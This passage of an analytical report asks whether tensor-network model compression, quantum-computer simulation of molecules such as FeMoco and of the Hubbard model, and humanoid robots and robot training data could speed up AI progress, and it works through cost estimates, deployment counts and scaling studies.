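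2 × 64χ + 2 × 64χ² numbers.

With χ = 64, this comes to about 532,000, or 32 times fewer than in the original matrix. A smaller χ saves more memory but loses more detail. Developers usually train the compressed model a little further to recover some of the lost accuracy.

According to the OECD, some research has found that compressing models with tensor networks reduces memory use and computation by a factor of 10 to 100, often with only a modest loss of accuracy. The OECD does not name the studies, so the range is a weak basis for a forecast. Companies already sell such compression tools. Headline savings are hard to interpret because developers can combine these tools with established methods such as quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 alone saves a factor of four, so if the combined method saves a factor of 12, the tensor network contributes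 only a factor of three.

Compression after training mainly reduces the compute needed to run models, but this could free compute for research. Suppose a developer uses a quarter of its compute to answer users, and compression cuts that amount tenfold. The share left for experiments and training then rises from 75% to 97.5%, a one-off gain of 1.3x. If effective compute grows 15x a year, that brings progress forward by about five weeks. The true gain would probably be smaller, because developers already compress their models in other ways and cheaper answers would attract more use.

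## Simulating materials and molecules on quantum computers

A quantum simulation of a molecule needs little input and returns a single number, the molecule's energy. It therefore avoids most of the loading and readout overhead that makes quantum computers impractical for training AI. Spiropulu and Neven expect the results to serve as training data for scientific AI models. Simulations might also help people find better materials for computing hardware.

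### Why some electrons are hard to simulate

A molecule's electrons occupy orbitals, each of which holds at most one spin-up and one spin-down electron. A configuration is one way of distributing the electrons among the orbitals, and the molecule's exact state is a superposition of all possible configurations. In the larger of two standard models of FeMoco, the iron-sulphur cluster in the nitrogen-fixing enzyme, 113 electrons share 76 orbitals, which allows about 4 × 10³⁵ configurations.

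In most molecules one electron configuration dominates, and classical programs start from it and add small corrections. The most widely used method, density functional theory (DFT), uses the overall density of electrons and an approximate formula for how electrons interact. These shortcuts become unreliable when many configurations have nearly the same energy. This condition, called strong correlation, is common in compounds of metals such as iron, nickel and copper.

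FeMoco contains seven iron atoms, each of which behaves like a small magnet. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, count 35 ways to arrange the magnets. Each arrangement has 18 ways to assign charges to the iron atoms, and three extra electrons can each occupy any of five orbitals. That makes 35 × 18 × 5³ = 78,750 possible starting points for a calculation, and starting from the wrong one can give the wrong energy.

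### How phase estimation finds an energy

A quantum computer can store the superposition directly, with one qubit for each combination of orbital and spin. The 76-orbital model takes 152 qubits. A state with a definite energy E changes over time t only by a phase, e^(−iEt), in units where Planck's constant drops out. Quantum phase estimation measures that phase:

1. The machine prepares an approximate version of the lowest-energy state, or ground state, using a classical calculation as a guide.
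2. It puts M extra qubits into equal superpositions of 0 and 1.
3. Each extra qubit controls how long the molecule's state evolves: the first for a time t, the next for 2t, then 4t and so on. The phase builds up only where the extra qubit is 1.
4. A quantum Fourier transform turns the accumulated phases into the binary digits of E, which the machine reads by measuring the M qubits.

Calculating an energy to M binary digits takes 2^M − 1 blocks of evolution in total (*Split-Evolution Quantum Phase Estimation for Particle-Conserving Hamiltonians*, 2026), so each additional digit doubles the work. Chemists usually want "chemical accuracy", an error below 1.6 thousandths of a hartree (the atomic unit of energy), or about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size changes a predicted reaction rate roughly fivefold. If the possible energies spanned 100 hartrees, chemical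 accuracy would take 16 digits and 65,535 blocks.

The approximate starting state is a mixture of the ground state and higher-energy states. If the ground state makes up a share γ of the mixture, each run finds its energy with probability γ, so the machine needs 1/γ runs on average. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) reports that FeMoco's reference configuration makes up 44.7% of the best approximate state found with standard orbitals, but only 4.7% with orbitals chosen to minimise the energy. Starting from that configuration alone would take about two runs with the standard orbitals and 21 with the energy-minimising ones. A starting state that combines many configurations needs fewer runs but takes longer to prepare.

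### Estimates for FeMoco

The number of logical qubits depends on how the machine performs the evolution. According to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), an older method that divides the evolution into many short steps needs only 111 logical qubits for the smaller, 54-orbital model, but about 10¹⁵ T gates. Newer methods need 1,137 logical qubits and 3.4 × 10⁸ T gates. Other researchers give the figure of 3.4 × 10⁸ in Toffoli gates, each of which takes about four T gates, so the true number may be closer to 1.4 × 10⁹ T gates. Most of the additional qubits are working space for the numbers that describe the molecule, which the machine has to look up repeatedly.

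Run times vary with the hardware. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) recalculates the leading estimates for the surface code, the standard error-correcting code for qubits that interact only with their neighbours on a grid. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues consider a superconducting circuit that strongly suppresses bit flips, leaving mainly phase errors to correct. They work at Alice & Bob, a French company that builds such circuits. Koh and colleagues consider trapped ions.

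| Model and hardware | Physical qubits | Time per run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeMoco, 54 orbitals, surface code | 3.22 million | 2.73 hours | 3,200 |
| FeMoco, 54 orbitals, cat qubits | 6,808 | 0.98 days | 370 |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals, surface code | 4.37 million | 8.71 hours | 1,000 |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals, cat qubits | 7,462 | 3.32 days | 110 |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals, trapped ions | 6.1 to 15.7 million | 1.38 days | 260 |

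The last column assumes that the machine runs all year without a break.

The small cat-qubit machine saves space by loading only a few numbers at a time, which raises the count for the 54-orbital model to 2 billion Toffoli gates. Kroell and colleagues also assume a bit-flip rate of only about one in 10¹⁶. At one in 10¹¹, the machine would need further protection and about 12,000 qubits. The trapped-ion estimate assumes a round of error checks every 100 microseconds, but a round on Quantinuum's Helios takes several milliseconds. At that speed, the estimated runtime would rise from 1.38 days to a month or more.

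### A model of superconductors

The Hubbard model is a much easier target, and physicists use it to study high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures far above those of ordinary superconductors. The model reduces a crystal to a grid of sites. Electrons lower their energy by hopping between neighbouring sites, with strength t, and two electrons on the same site add an energy U. The model is hardest to solve with classical methods when the material is doped, meaning it has somewhat more or fewer electrons than sites.

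Each site needs two qubits, one for each spin, so a grid of 8 by 8 sites needs 128 logical qubits plus some working space. Earl Campbell estimated in *Early fault-tolerant simulations of the Hubbard model* (2021) that around a million Toffoli gates, or four million T gates, could be enough for a useful calculation. A million Toffoli gates would take about three minutes at the 170 microseconds per gate that Babbush and colleagues assumed for superconducting hardware, and about an hour on a trapped-ion machine that performs a few hundred gates a second.

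The Hubbard model takes relatively little computation to simulate because it leaves out most of the chemistry. A real superconductor or battery electrode has several relevant orbitals per atom, and its electrons repel each other across sites as well as within them. Including all this would take far more computation. Physicists can also imitate the model without error correction, using cold atoms in a lattice of laser light, and recent experiments have reached temperatures several times lower than before.

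IBM's Starling, planned for 2029, is designed to run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits. It could therefore run a small Hubbard calculation, which needs far fewer gates than that. The 54-orbital FeMoco model needs nearly six times as many logical qubits as Starling will have, and more gates than it can run. The older method would fit on 200 qubits but would need 10 million times more gates than Starling can run.

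### What classical computers can already do

FeMoco is no longer a clear example of a problem that only a quantum computer can solve. In January 2026 Zhai and colleagues published a ground-state energy for the 76-orbital model with an estimated uncertainty of about chemical accuracy. They realised that the candidate states are mostly simple, and that the hard part is finding the one with the lowest energy among so many. They ranked the candidates using hundreds of calculations that each took little compute, then applied more accurate methods to the best ones. Two methods with different weaknesses gave consistent results.

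They estimated the final energy by extrapolating the trend in their results, and their best strict upper bound was 8.76 kilocalories per mole above that estimate. According to Kroell and colleagues, the calculation would ideally take less than a minute on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Reaching the same accuracy without extrapolating would take about 23 hours. They therefore treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing quantum designs rather than as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

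Koh and colleagues compared costs for seven systems: FeMoco, two smaller iron-sulphur clusters, a model of the drug-processing enzyme P450, and three models of a ruthenium catalyst. They priced classical computing at about 4 cents per core-hour and the quantum computer at $7,000 an hour. The quantum price is generous to quantum computing, because IonQ charges that much for exclusive use of a machine with 36 physical qubits, and these calculations need millions.

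Classical computing was cheaper for every system except possibly FeMoco. A quantum computer would have to cost no more than $1,388 an hour to match it on the hardest of the other six. For FeMoco, the break-even price was between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how the team extrapolated its classical results. The comparison also depends heavily on whether the user accepts extrapolation. Without it, a published estimate of 4 billion core-hours puts the classical calculation at about $170 million, compared with about $230,000 for one quantum run.

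A molecule's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to simulate, so larger molecules aren't automatically better targets for quantum computers. The break-even price was about $170 an hour for one of the iron-sulphur clusters, which has 36 orbitals, but only 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium model with 100 orbitals.

Neural networks also compete with quantum computers. Some represent the quantum state and adjust their weights to lower its energy, so they need no training data. Koh and colleagues infer from a published run time that one such network, QiankunNet, combined with a random-sampling method, used about 1.4 million core-hours on FeMoco. At their price per core-hour, that is about $56,000, a quarter of the cost of the quantum run. The comparison is rough, because a core-hour may do much more work on one supercomputer than on another.

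Other networks learn from large numbers of DFT calculations and then predict the energy of a new arrangement of atoms in a fraction of a second. They are fast enough to screen millions of candidate materials, but they also learn DFT's errors. These errors matter most for strongly correlated materials. Zhai and colleagues note that DFT results for FeMoco vary greatly with the approximate formula the researcher chooses.

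A quantum computer could supply accurate energies for these cases, where even computationally demanding classical methods can give wrong results without any sign of error. Koh and colleagues found that some published energies for the P450 model were too high by up to 20 times chemical accuracy, because the calculations had converged to a higher-energy state but appeared to have finished correctly.

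Phase estimation is vulnerable to the same mistake, because it usually starts from a classical approximation. In one P450 case, a starting state taken from the right solution had more than 10 billion times as much overlap with the best available ground state as one taken from the wrong solution. The number of runs needed grows as the overlap shrinks, so a quantum computer that started from the wrong solution would almost never find the true energy.

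### Simulated data for scientific models

For the 76-orbital FeMoco model, a surface-code machine with 4.37 million physical qubits could complete about 1,000 runs a year. Those runs would yield about 450 ground-state energies if the ground state made up 44.7% of the starting state, but fewer than 50 if it made up 4.7%. By comparison, Meta's OMol25 dataset, released in 2025 for training chemistry models, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations.

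Each quantum result also contains less information than a DFT result. A DFT calculation gives the energy and, for little extra work, the force on every atom. For 100 atoms, that is one energy and 300 force components, while phase estimation gives only an energy. Comparing two stages of a reaction requires an energy for each. The quantum result applies only to the chosen orbitals. Zhai and colleagues stress that the 76-orbital model leaves out other orbitals, the details of the surrounding protein and the movement of the atoms. A researcher would have to correct for these with classical methods before using the energy as training data.

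Running these simulations in bulk would be very expensive. At $7,000 an hour, a single 8.71-hour run costs about $61,000, so a million runs would cost $61 billion and keep 1,000 machines busy for a year. Smaller molecules take less time to simulate, but classical computers can usually handle them. The smallest iron-sulphur cluster that Koh and colleagues studied takes a quantum computer about half an hour, so one machine could do around 18,000 runs a year at roughly $3,400 each, compared with about $22 for an accurate classical calculation.

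A few hundred reliable energies could still be useful for calibration. Developers can train a network on millions of approximate results, then use a small set of accurate ones to correct for the errors in the approximations. They could also use the accurate energies to choose between DFT formulas or design a better one, which would improve later DFT calculations for similar materials. Both approaches work only if the errors follow a pattern that can be learned from a few hundred examples. In FeMoco, small changes can alter which of many competing states has the lowest energy, so the pattern may be hard to learn.

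### Better materials for computing hardware

Simulation could improve AI hardware by helping researchers find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, better magnetic memory materials or batteries that store more energy for data centres. Many candidate materials contain strongly correlated electrons, so calculations on quantum computers could improve on DFT.

Most of today's chips consist of materials such as silicon and copper, whose electrons classical methods describe fairly well. Chip makers' harder problems often involve defects, heat, and depositing very thin layers without damaging those beneath. Knowing a crystal's ground-state energy more accurately helps only a little with these. Even a successful prediction would still require years of laboratory and factory work.

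The US Energy Department's plans show where public funders expect the first benefits. In October 2026 the department published eight problems for judging whether an error-corrected quantum computer is useful to science. The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems* lists them, with some example targets:

| Field | Problem | Example target |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Reaction mechanisms in complex systems | |
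| Chemistry | Reaction dynamics in complex systems | |
| Materials | Equilibrium and ground states of quantum materials | Ground-state energy of the doped Hubbard model |
| Materials | Materials out of equilibrium and in extreme environments | How well a fusion reactor's wall material slows down particles |
| Subatomic physics | Dynamics and thermalisation of strongly interacting matter | |
| Subatomic physics | Physics at high density | |
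| Subatomic physics | Nuclear structure and interactions | Rates of a hypothetical nuclear decay, neutrinoless double beta decay |
| Applied mathematics | Linear systems and partial differential equations | A turbulent fluid flow |

None of the eight mentions chips or computing hardware. The ground states of quantum materials come closest, because the Hubbard model might help explain superconductivity. The chemistry problems could conceivably help with the chemicals that chip factories use, and fusion could one day power data centres, but both links are remote. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, listed drug discovery, catalysts, fusion materials and fundamental physics as possible uses, but not computing hardware, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Opens $215M Quantum Genesis Competition for Fault-Tolerant Systems*.

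The department will use the problems in a competition with up to $215 million in planned funding, though Congress still has to approve all but $2.5 million of it. To win the larger prizes, companies must demonstrate at least 100 logical qubits, with bonuses at 150 and 200. The machines should be capable of hundreds of millions of operations, and Gil thinks 100 logical qubits are possible as early as 2028, according to FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*. A small Hubbard model is a realistic target for such a machine. It might also be able to run enough gates for the 54-orbital FeMoco model, but even 200 logical qubits would be less than a fifth of the number that the fast method needs.

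Simulated data will probably matter before new hardware materials do, because developers can retrain a scientific model within weeks. If Starling arrives on time, researchers could begin using Hubbard calculations to test classical and neural-network methods around 2029 or 2030. Accurate energies for molecules like FeMoco will probably have to wait for larger machines in the 2030s. These data would improve models of chemistry and materials, which a general AI system could use as tools, but a few hundred energies a year would not make that system better at reasoning or writing code. A new chip material could affect general AI by making computation cheaper, though almost certainly not by 2030.

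## Robots in late 2026

Three of the claimed routes to faster AI depend on robots: collecting training data in the physical world, running laboratory experiments, and building chips, data centres and more robots. Unlike error-corrected quantum computers, robots are already common. About five million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most repeat movements that an engineer programmed. The claims about AI progress mainly concern newer robots that learn from examples and could, in principle, switch between tasks. Humanoids, which have roughly human proportions, attract the most attention.

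### From camera image to movement

An engineer programs an industrial arm by recording a series of positions, which the arm then repeats, usually to within a tenth of a millimetre. A fixture holds every part in the same place. If a part arrives five centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it, unless someone has added a camera and software to measure the shift. Setting up a new job is slow, but the arm can then repeat it millions of times.

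A learned controller calculates its movements from the current camera images. The main type is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. It operates in a loop:

1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists take pictures. Software converts the pictures, an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and the current joint angles into lists of numbers.
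2. The network combines these lists and produces a short sequence of target positions for every joint, called an action chunk.
3. A fast low-level controller compares each joint's position with its target hundreds of times a second or more, and adjusts the motors.
4. After the robot has carried out part of the chunk, the network takes new pictures and produces the next one.

The model π0, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published in 2024, produces chunks of 50 steps. At 50 steps a second, a chunk covers one second of movement. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 targets per step, so a chunk contains 700 numbers.

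A simple low-level controller sets the turning force τ on a joint by the rule

τ = k(q* − q) − cv.

Here q* is the target angle, q the actual angle and v the speed of the joint, while k and c are constants. The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second slows it so that it doesn't overshoot. If k is 50 newton-metres per radian and a stationary joint is 0.1 radians short of its target, the motor applies 5 newton-metres.

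Chunks are useful because large networks are slow. The largest version of RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model, had 55 billion weights and produced only one to three commands a second, too few for smooth or quick movement. But a robot carrying out a chunk relies on old pictures. If it takes new pictures every half second and a mug slips just after one is taken, the robot may keep moving towards the wrong place for almost half a second. The low-level controller can't correct this because it tracks the joints, not the mug.

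### How many humanoids there are

Published counts of the humanoid robots sold in 2025 range from 7,000 to about 18,000. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives the lowest count. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives the second highest, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives the highest. A figure from the research firm Omdia, published in the trade magazine All About Industries, falls between the lowest count and Counterpoint's.

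| Who counted | Humanoids in 2025 | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | about 7,000 | Sales of robots taller than 140 cm for commercial and professional use |
| Omdia | 13,317 | Deliveries worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Installations worldwide |
| IDC | over 18,000 | Shipments worldwide, including partly human forms |

Much of the range comes from whether shorter robots are counted. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but only 1,300 were full-size, according to IDC figures reported by CGTN (2026). If the whole industry had the same mix, IDC's 18,000 would include about 4,500 full-size robots. The federation also leaves out consumer and military humanoids, and it bases its figures on a sample of suppliers without scaling them up to the whole industry. But its definition is broad in one respect, because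 a robot must look human-like but doesn't need legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. IDC's definition is looser still and includes "semi-human" designs (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*).

The gap of almost 5,000 between Omdia and IDC is harder to explain. It probably doesn't come from AgiBot, because All About Industries gives 5,168 for that company, almost the same as IDC's figure. The analysts must differ over other manufacturers or over what counts as a humanoid. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, puts Chinese production at 12,800, or about 90% of the total, which implies roughly 14,200 worldwide.

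All these numbers are small compared with those for ordinary industrial robots. Factories installed about 542,000 of them in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, and more than 600,000 in 2025. Humanoid sales in 2025 therefore equaled 1% to 3% of industrial robot installations, depending on the count of humanoids. Companies also bought 117,500 robots built for transport and logistics, many times the number of humanoids by any count.

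Humanoid sales, however, are growing much faster. IDC's figure for 2025 was about six times that for 2024, and manufacturers shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the first-half total at over 22,000. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts it at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier.

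### Who buys them

Most buyers don't use humanoids for factory work. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. Counterpoint puts entertainment, data collection and research at more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, manufacturing at 13%, and warehousing and logistics at 5%. That works out to about 2,900 humanoids for manufacturing and 1,100 for warehousing and logistics. Factories install roughly 300,000 industrial robots every six months.

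TechNode's figures look very different. Industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about half the year before. "Commercial" could include robots that greet customers or dance at trade fairs, so the two sets of figures may be partly compatible. Neither set shows that most humanoids do the work of a factory employee.

Even the federation's narrow count includes many robots that do no productive work. The federation says the 7,000 humanoids it counted are intended for uses beyond research and entertainment. But its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies that use the robots to generate data for AI models had bought many of them. She also said carmakers, among the most important early customers, were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

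### Work in factories, warehouses and homes

The best-known pilot took place at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where humanoids from the US company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds. A single robot working ten-hour shifts on weekdays would reach 1,250 hours in about six months. The pilot shows that a humanoid can do a repetitive job on a real production line, but the amount of work was tiny for a car factory.

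Figure's targets were more than 99% correct placements per shift and no human interventions. At 72 parts an hour, a 99% success rate would mean about seven failures in a ten-hour shift, so the robot could meet both targets only by correcting its own failures or by doing much better than 99%. The job was well suited to a robot because the parts, the fixture and the sequence of movements hardly changed. A programmed arm could do similar work, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether humanoids can handle the variety that would justify their extra complexity.

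Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its humanoid robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Digit had worked there commercially since mid-2024, so it averaged roughly 300 containers per working day.

Speed is also a problem. MERICS cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". They could still be worth using, since a robot working at half speed for 16 hours would match one eight-hour human shift, but only if it needed little supervision and cost less per year than the worker.

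Homes are harder for robots because every home is different and people move the furniture. The company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. For chores the robot hasn't learned, customers can schedule a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely.

### How small errors add up

A robot can be good at every step of a long task and still usually fail to finish it. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is

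0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, or 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that failures are independent and permanent, but a robot can often try again. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 fails for good, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many mistakes. But a robot can't try again after it drops a glass or jams a machine.

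High reliability is also difficult to measure. Robotics papers often report ten or twenty attempts per task. Nine successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000, which would take 500 hours at one attempt a minute. The BMW pilot was long enough to measure failures that rare, but "more than 99%" could mean nearly one failure in 100 or one in 10,000.

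### Unfamiliar objects and places

Learned controllers do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. In the original RT-2 tests, the model succeeded on more than 90% of tasks like those it had trained on, but on only 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings. Learning from internet images and text clearly helped, since the researchers' previous model, which had not done so, succeeded on 32% of the unfamiliar tests.

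Simulated tests found a larger drop. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models that scored about 95% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, changing one condition at a time. Success fell below 30% after modest changes to the camera position or the robot's starting posture. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and further tests indicated that this was because the models mostly ignored them. They had learned which movement went with which scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also moved and replaced objects, and models that had scored above 90% fell to zero.

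These tests somewhat exaggerate the problem. LIBERO's training data has little variety, so a model can score well by memorising. Developers can also train on more varied scenes, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5 (2025), which controls a two-armed wheeled robot. The company collected about 400 hours of household work in roughly 100 locations, added data from other robots and the internet, and tested the model in homes that were not in the training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, cleared clothes from the floor and made beds. The model performed about as well as a version also trained on data from the test homes.

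This is the strongest evidence from 2025 that robots can learn skills that carry over to new places. However, the main score gave credit for partial progress, so a robot that put three of four plates in the sink would score 75% without finishing the job. The tasks were also similar to those in training, so the result is evidence about familiar chores in new rooms, and much weaker evidence about entirely new chores.

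Practice on a single task can make a robot much more reliable. For π*0.6, published in November 2025, Physical Intelligence let robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Developers can get useful reliability by specialising a general model, but each new job then needs its own practice, which weakens the hope of one robot that can start any job immediately.

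### Remote operation

Most current uses of humanoids are specialised and "often require human teleoperation", according to the International Federation of Robotics. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from elsewhere, usually with a headset and hand controllers that copy their movements. Relying on teleoperation conflicts with the federation's own definition of a humanoid, which requires a robot to operate autonomously. Manufacturers rarely publish how often a person intervenes, so people can learn little about a robot's autonomy from a video or a count of completed tasks unless the company states who controlled it.

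A robot that needs a full-time operator saves no labour, although it can let the operator work from somewhere safer or from a country with lower wages. Robots start to save labour when one person can look after several of them. Suppose each of ten robots needs help 5% of the time, at random moments. One operator would be busy for about half the day, but two or more robots would need help at once about 9% of the time, so some would have to wait. If each robot needed help 20% of the time, ten robots would need two operators even with perfect scheduling.

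Remote operation also produces recordings of movements that developers can use to train models, so a company may accept more of it than the immediate work would justify.

### Hands, batteries and safety rules

Tarre says IDC regards control of the arms and hands as a central technical challenge. Human fingertips are densely packed with touch receptors, which let people feel an object begin to slip and tighten their grip before it falls. Many robots have no comparable sense of touch and depend on cameras, but the hand often blocks the cameras' view. Robot hands are also fragile because many small motors, cables and joints have to fit into a narrow space. In the BMW pilot, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure's robot.

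Batteries limit how long humanoid robots can work, whereas industrial arms draw power from the wall. Unitree, the second-largest manufacturer, lists about two hours for its small G1 humanoid. If a robot works for two hours and then charges for one, covering two posts continuously takes at least three robots. Swapping batteries largely solves this. UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, though this requires spare batteries and a charging station.

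Robots with legs are harder to make safe. A factory can stop an industrial arm by cutting the power and locking the brakes, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. If it weighs 60 kilograms, the fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres. It therefore needs a way to stop that keeps it balanced or lowers it to the ground, even when the main computer has failed. Wheels avoid most of this problem, which is one reason to put a human-like upper body on a wheeled base.

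Learned control also makes robots harder to certify. An engineer can list every movement a programmed arm will make and fence off its reach, but a vision-language-action model may produce a new movement for every new image, so testers can only sample its behaviour. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* warns that such autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight much more complex, and calls for certification to international safety standards and clear rules on liability. Until those are in place, a factory can keep humanoids in areas that people don't enter, but this gives up much of the advantage of a human shape, which is that the robot can work alongside people in spaces designed for them.

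## Robot experience as training data

A working robot can record what its cameras saw, how its joints moved and whether the task succeeded, and developers can train the next controller on these recordings. Sacra, a research firm, describes a feedback loop in its profile of the robotics company Generalist AI. Robots at customers' sites produce data about tasks and failures, and these data improve the model. A better model makes the next installation faster and cheaper, and more installations produce more data.

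People often merge two claims about this loop. One is that robot data improve robots, which could speed up AI progress indirectly if those robots ran laboratories or built data centres. The other is that robot data improve AI in general, including models that write code or do research, which would speed up progress directly. There is much less evidence for the second claim.

### How success grows with data

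Robot recordings are so scarce that the largest scaling studies of 2026 mostly used video of people instead. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. People wear a camera on their heads while they cook, sew or repair things.
2. Software estimates the position of each hand in every frame and converts it into the movement a robot's hand would make.
3. A model learns to predict these movements from the images. This stage is called pretraining.
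4. Developers train the model further on a small number of recordings from the robot it will control.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe each hand with eight numbers: three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far the gripper should open. They calculate the opening g from the distance d between the thumb and index fingertips:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed).

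They pretrained models on 100 to 10,000 hours of video. Each model then learned from the same 2,500 simulated robot demonstrations, 50 for each of 50 two-armed tasks. The success rate S, in percent, rose with the number of hours H roughly as

S = a + b log₁₀H.

The slope b, the gain from ten times as much video, was 4.4 points when the test scenes looked like the demonstrations, 15.9 when the backgrounds and table surfaces changed, and 10.2 when the clutter, lighting and table height changed as well. Pretraining therefore helped most in unfamiliar scenes. At a slope of 15.9, doubling the video adds 4.8 points.

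The team also tried a design that first predicts a short video of what will happen next, then chooses movements to match it. In tests with changed backgrounds, its success rate rose from 49% with 100 hours of training data to 73% with 50,000.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested a real robot on harder hand movements, such as picking one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average score, with credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as pretraining grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

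*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found much smaller gains. It kept the robot data fixed and used between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video. With all the video, the error in predicted wrist positions was 10% to 20% lower, but errors in wrist rotation and finger movements did not fall consistently. The success rate on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action model, and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a model that also predicts video. Each test had only 240 attempts, so chance could explain either increase.

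Dyna Robotics has gone furthest, with a model pretrained on over a million hours of human video. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the average score on the company's own tests of 14 tasks rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The average rose smoothly, but performance on some tasks changed abruptly. For example, the model never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

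| Study | Hours of human video | Measure | Change | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-HumanWAM*, first design | 100 to 10,000 | Success, changed backgrounds | 25% to 58% | 16 points |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, video first | 100 to 50,000 | Success, changed backgrounds | 49% to 73% | 9 points |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 | Score with partial credit | 0.30 to 0.71 | 0.32 |
| *EgoStudy*, vision-language-action model | about 18 to 1,850 | Success, simulated kitchen | 38% to 44% | 3 points |
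| Dyna Robotics | 1,000 to 1 million | Company's aggregate score | 20% to 53% | 11 points |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but in every study, each further gain of the same size takes about ten times as much data as the last.

Model size has received less attention. *Teach and Grow* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which robot performance improved roughly as a power law with model size, computing power and data. Because robots must respond quickly, they can't use ever larger models as freely as chatbots can.

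### Why variety matters more than hours

Additional hours of data help mainly when they contain something new. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which performance in new settings followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects, while additional demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that the variety of tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations per task. It also notes that OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, performed better after its developers removed an entire robot dataset from the training data.

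*Open-HumanWAM* tested the effect of task variety directly with two series of datasets. In one, the number of tasks grew from 62 at 100 hours to 2,288 at 5,000 hours. In the other, even the 100-hour dataset covered all 2,288 tasks. Both series ended with the same 5,000 hours, so they differed only in the smaller datasets. With changed backgrounds, the fitted slopes imply that the 100-hour dataset with 2,288 tasks beat the one with 62 by roughly 8 points.

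Varied training data is not always enough. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a robot can handle new places and objects well and still lack precision, which depends on the quality of the movements in its training data. A robot that assembles small parts may therefore need many recordings of that exact job.

### Human video compared with robot recordings

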